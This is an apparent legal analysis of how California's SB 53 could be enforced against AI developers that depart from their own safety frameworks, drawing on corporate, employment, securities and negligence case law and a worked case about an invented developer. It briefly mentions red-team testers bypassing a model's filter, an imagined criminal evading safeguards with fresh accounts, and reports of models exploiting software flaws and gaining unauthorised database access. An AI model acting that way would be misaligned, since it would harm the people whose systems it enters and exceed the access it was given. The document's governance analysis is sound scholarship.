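In 2004, News Corporation wanted to move its legal home from Australia to Delaware. Australian investors objected that a Delaware board could adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote. A poison pill is a takeover defence that typically lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount.

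The two sides negotiated over five issues. News Corporation put its promises on three of them into its charter, which a board can't change without shareholders' approval, and Murdoch signed agreements on a fourth. The fifth was poison pills, and the company's general counsel said there was too little time to draft a charter provision on them. The board instead adopted a policy that any pill would expire after a year unless shareholders voted to extend it.

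Shareholders approved the move on 26 October 2004. Thirteen days later Liberty Media emerged as a possible hostile bidder, and the board adopted a poison pill. The board announced that it might or might not follow its policy in future, and a year later it extended the pill without a shareholder vote.

In *UniSuper Ltd. v. News Corporation* (2005), Chancellor Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed with News Corporation that a board can usually revoke its policies at will. But he let the investors' contract claim proceed because they alleged that the board had also promised to keep the policy at issue in place in return for their votes. Chandler wondered why sophisticated investors had accepted a policy, which he called "a more transitory right" than a charter provision.

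A framework under SB 53 resembles a company's bylaws, its standing rules for governing itself, more than a board policy. Many Delaware boards can amend bylaws without asking shareholders, but they have to follow each bylaw until they amend it. Similarly, because SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, the developer can change the framework but can't depart from it as it could from an ordinary policy.

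A court could still apply Chandler's distinction between having a policy and promising to keep it. If a developer promised a customer not to weaken its testing for two years, the customer might be able to enforce that promise as a contract, even though SB 53 would let the developer amend its framework the next day.

### Directors who never asked

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee a company. This is called a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored red flags. Showing that the company broke its rules or that its reporting system failed isn't enough.

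Such claims rarely succeed, but one against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, survived a motion to dismiss. In 2015 the company's products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of positive listeria tests at some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them, according to Skadden (2019). Managers also decided for themselves whether to report to the board on food safety (JD Supra).

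In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors pointed to their company's compliance with food regulations. Chief Justice Strine of the Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue. He answered that "nominal compliance" didn't show that the board had any system of its own for monitoring food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

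This reasoning would help a court interpret the governance passages of a safety framework. Suppose a developer writes that its board oversees catastrophic risk. If the directors received quarterly updates on "operations", and managers chose whether those updates mentioned safety, a court could find that the developer hadn't carried out the oversight it described.

The attorney general wouldn't need to prove the directors' bad faith, since the duty to comply has no stated fault requirement. The penalty would fall on the company, though, not on the directors personally.

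SB 53 may still increase directors' own exposure to liability, because a board that knowingly lets a large developer ignore its SB 53 framework is letting the company break the law, which Delaware courts treat as bad faith. Ignoring a voluntary safety policy is usually a business decision, even if it may be a bad one.

### Handbooks that become contracts

Employment law is closer to SB 53, because an employer can bind itself by issuing a policy it never negotiated. In *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co.* (1995), two demoted managers who had lost about a quarter of their pay sued for breach of contract, relying largely on the company's detailed "Positive Discipline Guidelines". The California Supreme Court held that such policies can be enforceable.

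John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than 20 years when it closed his six-person unit, moved the work to another office and laid him off. He argued that Bechtel's personnel policies, together with his long service and good reviews, amounted to a promise to dismiss him only for good cause. Bechtel answered that its policies expressly let it dismiss employees at its option.

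In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), Justice Baxter held that this disclaimer didn't settle the matter. Bechtel had also written detailed procedures for dismissals and layoffs, and a jury could find that it had bound itself to follow them. One of the documents containing these procedures was labelled "Guidelines", and Bechtel had distributed it mainly to supervisors. But it was at least six single-spaced pages long, and Bechtel had instructed Guz's supervisor to follow it. Baxter thought a jury could treat it as part of the contract too.

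But Guz lost his broader claim. Bechtel had written rules about how to choose people for a layoff, but none about when it could close a unit. Baxter refused to infer a general promise of job security from vague evidence "shaken together in a bag", and held that the implied covenant of good faith couldn't create one. The lower court still had to consider whether Bechtel had broken its layoff procedures.

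Both parts of the decision make sense for safety frameworks. A developer shouldn't be able to escape a detailed testing procedure by calling it guidance, but nor should the attorney general be able to combine separate passages on testing, monitoring and security into a general promise to release only safe models, if the developer never made one.

Guz also had to show that he and Bechtel both understood the policies as binding. The attorney general does not have to show a shared understanding, because the legislature has made frameworks binding.

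### Ending a policy

An employer that has bound itself by a policy can usually end it. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised to retrain and reassign managers whose jobs it eliminated. It said it would keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April, because it wanted more flexibility to compete. Sixty former managers sued.

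In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the company. Justice Chin wrote for the majority that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned. The managers objected that a promise the company could cancel was illusory. Chin replied that Pacific Bell had to follow the policy for as long as it remained in effect.

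The same is true of a framework, as it was of the State Department's regulations in *Service*.

The notice requirement also supports the view that an unpublished amendment can't excuse a breach. Pacific Bell's managers learned of the change more than five months before it took effect.

SB 53 doesn't require a waiting period, though, so a developer could apparently publish a weaker framework and release a model under it on the same day. The Arizona Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in a 1999 case that Chin discusses, in which an employer replaced its seniority rule for layoffs and laid off the plaintiffs ten days later. The court required employees to agree to such a change, partly because an employer could otherwise change the terms and dismiss someone on the same day. SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the developer to agree to a change in its framework.

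In the Pacific Bell case, the company had promised to keep the policy until a particular condition occurred, and it chose not to argue in court that the condition had occurred. Chief Justice George, dissenting, thought the company therefore had to keep the policy. Chin thought the condition was too indefinite to fix how long the policy would last.

A developer could write a more definite condition, such as a promise to keep a biological-weapons test until a named government institute publishes a better one. Anyone could check whether the institute had done so, so the company might be bound by such a promise in an employment contract, even under Chin's reasoning. Under SB 53, the developer could probably still amend the promise, because the legislature allowed modifications and made no exception for such promises.

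### When a statement is specific enough to be false

Investors who lose money after a scandal often search the company's published policies for a false statement. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's ethics code, then resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken it, including by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and investors sued for fraud.

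In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard Co.* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected investors' securities fraud claim over the company's ethics code. It called the code inherently aspirational, because such a code describes how staff ought to behave without guaranteeing that they always will. The court also noted that securities rules call for public companies to disclose their ethics codes, and it worried that the investors' theory would turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

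The Second Circuit's *Singh v. Cigna Corporation* (2019) further clarifies how specific a statement has to be. Cigna, a health insurer, had bought a Medicare business for $3.8 billion. It told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with applicable requirements and expected to spend significant resources on compliance. Between April 2014 and December 2015, regulators sent it more than 75 notices of violations, and in January 2016 they barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers.

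Judge Cabranes held that no reasonable investor would have relied on Cigna's general statements as assurances that it was obeying the rules. Cigna had also warned alongside them that the rules were complicated and kept changing. He called its ethics code a textbook example of "puffery", meaning statements too general for anyone to rely on.

He contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a manufacturer in an earlier case. JinkoSolar had told investors that it had installed pollution equipment, kept environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and had received no penalties for serious violations. An investor could reasonably conclude that the company had its pollution under control. Such a description can mislead even if the equipment and teams exist, because the Second Circuit considers context as well as literal truth.

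A statement is therefore more likely to be false or misleading in the legal sense if a reader could in principle check it and the company presents it with confidence. "An independent laboratory tested this model in May" meets both conditions, while "We take safety seriously" does not meet the first because a reader has nothing to check.

Context can also give a code of conduct more legal weight. Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of New York* (2019) describes a ruling in a case against the jewellery company Signet, three months after the Cigna decision. Investors alleged that Signet's codes misrepresented its policies on sexual harassment and merit-based promotion. The judge refused to end the case early, because the Cigna decision did not protect every code of conduct from such claims.

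These cases are most useful for applying SB 53's false-statement rule, which requires a court to decide whether a developer's statement is materially false or misleading. They also support distinguishing a framework's aims from its procedures. OpenAI's description of its sandbox resembles JinkoSolar's description of its equipment, while OpenAI's mission statement is closer to Cigna's ethics code.

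Courts should be more careful about treating a developer's general claim of compliance as puffery. Investors learned little about what Cigna actually did from its statement that it had procedures for complying with Medicare rules. But when a developer says it complied with its framework, readers can read the framework to see what that involves, and the false-statement rule expressly covers such claims.

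The Hewlett-Packard decision applies even less to a duty to "comply with" a framework. Hurd's misconduct didn't make the ethics code false, because the company had never said that everyone would obey it. If a developer's chief executive breaks a procedure in its framework, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the framework was false when the company published it, because the legislature required the company to follow the procedure as well as publish it. Shareholders who sued over the same breach would still have to meet the stricter requirements of securities law.

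### Safety rules as evidence of care

On a wet afternoon in January 1962, Officer Abraham Weber was driving to a suspected bank robbery in Los Angeles, with his lights and siren on, when he hit Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Several witnesses said Dillenbeck had a green light. Dillenbeck died two days later. Witnesses for the family put Weber's speed at 40 to 60 miles per hour, while Weber said he was doing 30.

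The police department's training bulletins advised officers crossing a blind intersection against a signal to slow to about 15 miles per hour. The trial judge wouldn't let the family show the bulletins to the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), Justice Tobriner of the California Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The legal standard was what a reasonable emergency driver would have done. The city's safety bulletins didn't set that standard, but they were evidence of it, because an employer that writes a safety rule has made an informed judgment about which precautions are practical. Separately, the driver's failure to follow his employer's rule was evidence of carelessness.

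The city argued that the bulletins were only guidance and left officers some discretion. Tobriner replied that a discretionary guideline counts if it shows specifically how the employer balanced safety against efficiency. He cited an earlier case about a railway rule that required a worker to stand at the rear of a train "when practicable". A rule that only told employees to be careful would add nothing, because the law already requires that. Justice Burke dissented, describing the bulletins as illustrated lessons, nearly 20 years old, from which the majority had lifted a few sentences.

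A court applying SB 53 could use Tobriner's test to decide which discretionary passages have enough content to enforce. Unlike "We act responsibly", the passage "We test for dangerous capabilities before release, and repeat the tests after significant further training where practicable" shows how a company balances caution against speed.

The words "comply with" give a developer's own rule a much stronger role than the city's rule had. The city could still tell a jury that its rule demanded more than reasonable care, and Tobriner thought it might say this about its advice that officers should assume all other drivers are partially deaf. A developer can't defend itself against an SB 53 penalty by arguing that a promised test was more than a reasonable company would have done, because the framework in which it promised the test is the standard.

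A person injured with the help of an AI model might try to apply this stricter standard in an ordinary negligence case. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence when someone violates a safety statute and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Plaintiff Magazine's *The right way, or the lazy way* calls such a violation "powerful evidence of negligence". The victim could argue that a developer violates SB 53 when it breaks its framework, so the court should presume negligence.

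Courts should probably treat the framework as Tobriner treated the bulletins, letting a jury consider a breach as evidence of negligence without presuming negligence from it. The presumption makes sense when a legislature has decided what reasonable care requires. In SB 53 the legislature decided only that developers must follow their own procedures, and one developer's procedures may be far more demanding than another's.

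### The cost of setting high standards

The worry that enforcement leads companies to write weaker rules also arises in private law. Petesch, an employment lawyer, told CFO that Bechtel had come close to being punished for good corporate citizenship. Petesch thought a ruling against the company might have deterred other employers from adopting "compassionate and wise personnel policies".

Tobriner considered the same worry about safety rules. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs after an accident, because owners might put off repairs if they could be used as evidence. An employer might likewise avoid writing safety rules that a plaintiff could later show to a jury. Tobriner thought this danger was smaller than the one with repairs, for two reasons. Safety rules almost certainly reduce an employer's total liability, because they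 prevent accidents. And since breaking a rule is only evidence of negligence, the employer can still explain why it shouldn't count for much.

Both reasons are weaker for SB 53. A bus company that abandons its safety rules will soon pay for more crashes, but an AI developer could weaken its framework and go years without a catastrophe, and so without a lawsuit. The second reason barely applies, because under SB 53 breaking the rule is itself a violation, not just evidence of one.

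The worry is therefore more serious here than it was in Dillenbeck's case, but the legislature partly addressed it in other ways. An employer could respond by having no handbook, but a large developer must publish a framework, so customers, employees and journalists can see whether it is weaker than a competitor's. The maximum penalty is also small for a company of that size, and would probably harm it less than a reputation for weak safety practices.

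This doesn't guarantee that developers will write ambitious frameworks, but it suggests that courts should protect high standards by treating stated aims as aims rather than as binding commitments, and by keeping penalties low for minor lapses. Courts should not protect them by excusing a developer that skipped a specific test its framework required.

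## Proving that a developer departed from its framework

A developer that skips a test its framework requires has broken SB 53, but a court can penalise it only if the attorney general proves what happened. The developer holds most of the records and employs most of the witnesses, and no official inspects it routinely. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

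### Four things to prove

Large AI companies are unlikely to dispute that the Act covers them. Beyond that, the attorney general has to prove four things:

1. A particular version of the framework was in force on the day in question.
2. A sentence in it required the developer to do something, or not to do it.
3. The facts that trigger the requirement had occurred.
4. The developer's act or omission was contrary to the sentence.

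To prove a departure, the attorney general must show that the commitment applied to the model in question. If a framework requires outside testing only for models "significantly more capable" than the last one, skipping the test is a departure only if the new model was significantly more capable.

SB 53 sets no standard of proof for penalty suits, so California's ordinary civil standard should apply. Under section 115 of the Evidence Code, that is a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the breach more likely than not occurred. Where the California Legislature wanted a higher standard in SB 53, it specified one, as when it required a developer sued by a whistleblower for retaliation to prove part of its defence by "clear and convincing evidence".

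Each side ordinarily has to prove the facts its own claim or defence depends on. The attorney general must therefore prove the breach, even when that means proving a negative, such as that no test took place. A developer that relies on the good-faith exception to the false-statement rule would probably have to prove that its statement was honest and reasonable.

It is less clear who must prove that an exception in the developer's own framework applies. Suppose the developer promised outside testing "except in a security emergency". Once the attorney general has shown that no test took place, it makes sense for the developer to prove the emergency, because it is claiming the exception and has the evidence. A phrase like "where appropriate" is harder to treat this way, because it limits the promise itself.

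### Finding the right version

Proving what a framework said can be difficult, even though the Act requires developers to publish their frameworks. *Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, found nine cases in which a developer had changed a file's text but kept the same version label or web address. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting a surname. But in March 2025, Meta deleted wording that had extended its framework to models that only matched the existing frontier. As a result, copies of "version 1.1" downloaded a few weeks apart could contain different commitments.

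Outsiders also lose access to old versions. Anthropic's changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its portal by the time Zhu collected the documents. According to the changelog, the company revised its risk tiers in March, but a reader can't compare the old tiers with the new ones. The attorney general could demand the missing versions from Anthropic, but anyone else would need a copy saved at the time.

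A developer's summary of its changes is a poor substitute for the old text. Zhu examined 392 material changes across eight revisions and found that in 64% of them, a reader could not learn from the developer's account what had changed and in which direction. In roughly half of those cases, the developer did mention the general type of commitment. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentage is less certain than the general pattern.

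### What the developer publishes and reports

The transparency report that accompanies a new model is the obvious place to start. It must cover the assessment results, the steps taken under the framework, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The attorney general can use these statements against the developer. The omission of a promised test is a reason to investigate, though the developer may have run the test and summarised it badly.

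An earlier version of SB 53 would have produced better evidence than the enacted one. According to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have had to disclose how long outside testers had access to a model, whether they were independent, and what restrictions they worked under. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasons for going ahead and how it decided. The legislature then simplified the disclosure rules, so a developer can now report that an outside laboratory took part in testing without disclosing that the laboratory had only two days of access.

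The duty to keep redacted passages for five years helps a little, but it covers only what the developer removed from a published document, not test logs, minutes or messages.

Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that developers keep significant discretion over what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers could also understate the risks, but argues that they have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record that officials can use if a safety claim later proves false. The record deters developers only if they expect someone to check it against the facts.

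It isn't clear whether the attorney general will see these summaries. The Act exempts them from public-records requests and requires the Office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The attorney general may have to get them from the developer.

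Incident reports are useful mainly for showing investigators where to look. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't have to include whether the developer had followed its framework. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer that skips a test without hurting anyone usually has nothing to report.

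### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who knows about a harmless breach and wants to reveal it. SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. A developer violates the Act if it fails to comply with its own framework, so an engineer who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger.

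If the developer dismisses her and she sues, she has to prove only that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The company must send monthly updates to the person who complained and share complaints and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the complaint accuses. This can produce evidence of what directors knew. If they received a complaint about missing tests in April and the company released another untested model in June, they can't easily say that they didn't know about the problem.

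The main weakness of the whistleblower protections is their narrow coverage. The bill's July version protected employees generally, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final Act covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include a biosecurity tester, but probably not a marketing manager who learned that executives had set the launch date before the safety review.

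"Illusion" is a little strong, because section 1102.5 of the Labor Code still protects other employees who report violations of law to the government. But neither law protects an employee who goes to a journalist, and ARI expected enforcement to depend partly on the press.

### Outside evaluators and internal records

An outside laboratory knows when it received a model, what it tested and what it found, but it may not know whether anyone at the company read its report. It may also have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the July bill, a developer could not have used a contract to stop a firm that helped it assess catastrophic risk from reporting violations to the attorney general. The enacted Act has no such rule, so a laboratory might have to wait for a subpoena before disclosing what it knows.

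Internal messages, calendars and decision logs are the best evidence of how a company made a judgment, and the attorney general can subpoena them before suing. California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and announced the lawsuit in November.

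These records also have limits as evidence. A company can withhold confidential legal advice, and an employee who expects a regulator to read a decision log will write it with that reader in mind. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) warns that staff who expect a reviewer to examine their communications may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

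### A worked case

Northmere, an invented developer, published version 3 of its framework on 2 March 2027. It made two promises:

- An independent laboratory will test every new frontier model before release.
- Northmere will release a model only with safeguards "judged sufficient by the Safety Committee", a group of five employees.

It released a new model called Tern on 14 September 2027.

The attorney general can use a few dated documents to prove that Northmere broke the testing promise. A web archive shows version 3 on Northmere's site on 13 September, and Northmere published no change until October. The launch announcement gives the release date. Northmere's contract with Pell Laboratory, the only laboratory it hired, gives Pell access to Tern from 21 September, and Pell delivered its report on 8 October. A manager at Pell confirms the dates.

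Neither Northmere's reasons for launching early nor Pell's reassuring results change that, though the results may reduce the penalty.

The dates would be less decisive if Pell had tested an earlier version of Tern in July. The parties would then argue about whether Northmere's changes in August were large enough to make Tern a different model from the one Pell tested. The attorney general would need training records and probably an expert.

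The promise about safeguards is much harder. The minutes of the committee's meeting on Friday 10 September state that it "judged the safeguards sufficient" by five votes to none. On paper, Northmere complied. A subpoena produces more:

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The head of product tells the committee's chair that the launch date is fixed and asks for approval by Friday. |
| 8 September | The committee's secretary creates draft minutes that already record approval. |
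| 9 September, 6:40 p.m. | Testers send the committee a 64-page report. They got past Tern's filter in 31 of 200 attempts. |
| 9 September, 10:15 p.m. | The chair writes to a colleague: "Too many for the filter alone, but account monitoring should catch repeat attempts." |
| 10 September | The document system shows that three of the five members opened the report before the 25-minute meeting. |

One member testifies that she never opened the report and thought the executives had already decided. The chair and two others say they read it and remember discussing account monitoring for about ten minutes. The fifth remembers very little.

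Most of the suspicious evidence has an innocent explanation. Secretaries often draft minutes in advance, and executives often press committees to meet a deadline. The 31 successful attempts show that the filter could be bypassed, but it was only one of the safeguards. The chair's message is the best evidence on either side. She wrote it before anyone had accused the committee of anything, and she gave a safety reason. Three of the five members probably formed a real opinion, so the attorney general would probably lose on this promise.

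Now suppose the chair had written "Haven't read it, and we're not reopening this", and nobody remembered any discussion. The vote, the minutes and the safeguards would be the same, but the attorney general would probably win. Evidence about Tern itself can't distinguish the two versions of the case. Joseph Accardi's case failed at this stage because he lacked evidence against the board members' denials.

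### Missing records

Northmere kept good records, but SB 53 doesn't generally require developers to do so. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the Act's treatment of accountability as vague, partly because the Act doesn't require traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a company reached a decision.

A missing record can sometimes prove that an event never happened. Section 1272 of the Evidence Code allows this inference if the business regularly recorded such events and kept the records, so that the absence of a record is a trustworthy sign that the event did not occur. If Northmere had a laboratory report for each of its previous eleven models and none for the twelfth, a judge could reasonably conclude that nobody tested the twelfth. A missing report would show very little at a company that never filed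 its reports.

If a developer promised to keep a record, failing to produce it is easier to pursue because the missing record is itself a breach. If a developer deliberately destroyed its records, the court can hold that against it. A disorganised developer that never promised to keep records may escape liability, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to make that promise.

### Uncertain test results

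Safety tests produce estimates. Suppose a model completes 46 of 100 tasks that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 56%. Whether the developer could release the model under its framework depends on how the developer wrote the threshold.

| The framework says the developer will not release | Can the attorney general prove a breach? |
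|---|---|
| a model that scores 50% or more on this test | No, because the model scored 46%. |
| a model that can complete at least half of such tasks | Probably not. On this result alone, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that it can. |
| a model unless testing rules out that it can complete half of such tasks | Yes, because the test didn't rule that out. |

Under the middle wording, the uncertainty helps the developer, because the attorney general has to show that the model was more likely than not over the threshold. An expert might still show that the testers used weak methods and that the model could do much better than 46%. Under the last wording, the developer has promised to hold back a model when it doesn't know whether the model is over the threshold. The attorney general still has the burden of proof, but now has to prove only that the developer didn't know, and can do so with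 the developer's own test report.

### Hindsight and harm

An incident makes an earlier judgment look worse. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out thought that outcome had been more predictable than people who didn't know did.

Suppose that in December 2027 a criminal gets past Tern's safeguards by opening a new account for every attempt. The chair's message is still as good evidence as it was before the attack of what she believed on 9 September, which is the belief that matters. But her faith in account monitoring now looks naive, and a judge might doubt that she ever held it. Investigators should therefore use documents that predate the release to establish what the committee knew before they consider the attack.

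The harm from the attack does not by itself prove a breach, but it could lead to relevant evidence. Investigators might find, for example, that Northmere had never switched the monitoring on, and could then ask whether the committee knew.

A breach without harm has the opposite problem. Northmere's failure to test Tern in time is easy to prove, but if nothing goes wrong, perhaps nobody will ask Pell for its dates. A careful reader might notice the gap in the transparency report, but otherwise the attorney general depends on an employee coming forward. Enforcement is therefore likely to concentrate on developers that have had incidents, which may not be the ones that break their frameworks most often.

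### Proposals for checking compliance

Regular outside reviews would catch some breaches that hurt nobody. Homewood and colleagues proposed voluntary outside reviews before SB 53 passed. They distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough.

One proposal is for companies to turn their vague commitments into specific checks before a review. To test whether a safety case (the company's argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release, a reviewer could then ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor it and whether it reviews its threat model every quarter. This takes more resources than grading the framework directly, and rigid checks may not suit new risks, but it leaves less to interpretation.

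A review's value as evidence depends on what the reviewer saw. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm examines high-level material such as published documents, organisation charts and board minutes. At Northmere, a reviewer with only this material could have noticed that Pell's work began after the launch, if the published reports gave the dates, but would have seen the committee's unanimous vote and found nothing wrong with it. To find out whether the committee had actually judged the safeguards, the reviewer would have needed internal messages and interviews.

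Few firms could do every part of a compliance review well. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms highly for compliance work and poorly for knowledge of frontier AI, and rate specialist AI evaluators the other way round, so they suggest combining the two. Reviewers may also be lenient in order to keep a client, and employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation. The evidence that reviews improve compliance comes mostly from other industries.

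In their November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues found that some risks that had seemed hypothetical when SB 53 passed had since been documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. They concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

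Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that legislators sent Governor Newsom a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have private, independent verification organisations examine claims about AI safety. Interest in mandatory audits extends well beyond California, though Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

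Better evaluation of models would only partly help the attorney general. An evaluator who finds that Tern is safe hasn't shown that Northmere tested it on time or that the committee made a judgment. An auditor has to examine the company's conduct to establish those facts, as Illinois will require.

Zhu's proposal would take much less work. SB 53 already requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what it changed. Zhu would require a list of every material change and its direction, which a reader could check against the text. A marked-up copy would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This would establish what a company had promised on the day it released a model, though not whether it kept those promises.

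## Good-faith and reasonableness defenses

A developer that broke its framework may have been trying to follow it. It may have misread a sentence, for example, or trusted a laboratory that made a mistake. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only a developer's statements. The legislature left open whether an honest failure to follow the framework is still a violation.

### Two conditions, one rule

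The exception protects a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so the developer must have both believed the statement and had a sound basis for it. Suppose an executive announces, wrongly, that a new model can't help anyone make a chemical weapon. If she believed this but never looked at the test results, she was honest but not reasonable. If the published results supported her but she had privately learned that the testers used a broken copy of the model, her statement might seem reasonable to an outsider, but she didn't make it in good faith. Contract law, by contrast, often requires only honesty when a decision depends on someone's personal judgment.

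The California Legislature attached the exception only to the false-statement rule, so it covers neither the duty to comply nor the duty to publish a transparency report with each new model. An attorney general who expected to lose under the false-statement rule could therefore argue that a report whose results are wrong because of an honest mistake isn't the "compliant document" the Act requires. A court should be slow to accept that argument. Developers make many of their statements about risk in these reports, so accepting it would leave the exception protecting very little.

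### A late addition

In July 2025 the bill banned materially false statements without any exception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was proposing to extend the ban to statements about whether a developer had complied with its safety protocol, the bill's earlier term for the framework. The committee's next analysis, dated 11 September and also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the exception among 13 ways in which lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

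The bill's July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol. The September text also required them to "comply with" it and made failing to do so a separate ground for a penalty. Within about two months, the drafters wrote both an express duty to comply and a good-faith exception, but did not connect the two.

The July amendments would also have set maximum penalties according to what the developer knew and how dangerous the violation was:

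| | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Material risk of one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | $100,000 | $1 million, then $10 million for later violations |

Under this scheme, a developer that didn't know it was violating the law still faced a penalty, but a lower one. Lawmakers later replaced all four categories with a single maximum of $1 million and told courts to set the amount by the "severity" of the violation. They also removed the 30-day correction period.

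### The case for strict liability

The main argument for strict liability, under which a developer is liable even if it wasn't at fault, is that the legislature wrote a good-faith exception for false statements but none for noncompliance. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident strengthens this argument because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer therefore can't be late in reporting an incident it doesn't know about. The legislature took account of what the developer knew or believed in the rules on false statements and reporting, but not in the duty to comply.

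Business groups also read the bill as covering innocent mistakes. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation and for enforcement to focus on "material failures to comply", but the legislature granted neither request.

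That refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the time of the committee's hearing it was too late to add anything to the bill. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, and according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, the day after the hearing. The loss of the 30-day correction period is better evidence, because lawmakers had that provision before them and removed it.

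### The case for requiring fault

A developer could answer that the legislature never thought about the question. The committee's list of 13 changes doesn't mention the addition of "comply with", and its summary still described a duty to "create, implement, and publish" a framework. In July, the bill's supporters had already told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that developers would have to "write, publish, and follow" their protocols. The legislature may have added the new words only to clarify "implement". If so, it is risky to treat the missing exception as deliberate.

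This is the developer's best argument. One of the weaker ones starts from the fact that SB 53 imposes a penalty. Courts usually presume that a criminal law requires some fault even if the legislature didn't mention it. In *In re Jorge M.* (2000), a case about a teenager with an illegal assault weapon, the California Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that he knew, or should have known, about the features that made the gun illegal. But he had been accused of a serious crime. Courts are more willing to accept strict liability in business regulation when the penalties are light, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue in the preceding year.

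Another argument rests on the word "implement". A company that trains its staff, assigns responsibilities and checks their work has implemented its framework, even if someone occasionally makes a mistake. If the whole duty were to have such a system, an isolated and unavoidable error wouldn't violate it. However, "implement" was already in the bill when the drafters added "comply with", and the penalty section refers only to failing to comply. Reading both terms as a duty to maintain a good system would make the added words redundant.

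The developer could also cite the California Legislature's finding that safety will depend partly on companies "taking due care", which is the language of negligence. However, the legislature wrote that it intends the Act to create transparency, "but" that safety will also depend on due care. This contrast suggests that the legislature hoped for due care in addition to what it required.

Finally, many frameworks leave decisions to the developer's judgment. A developer that promised only to use its own judgment complies by judging honestly, even if the decision turns out badly, so the law doesn't need a fault requirement to spare it a punishment that would seem unfair. The dispute about fault therefore matters mainly for firm promises, such as a promise to run a particular test.

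Strict liability fits the Act better on the whole, although the drafting history leaves real room for doubt. Strict liability is less harsh than it sounds, because the Act sets a maximum penalty but no minimum.

### Four ways to fail honestly
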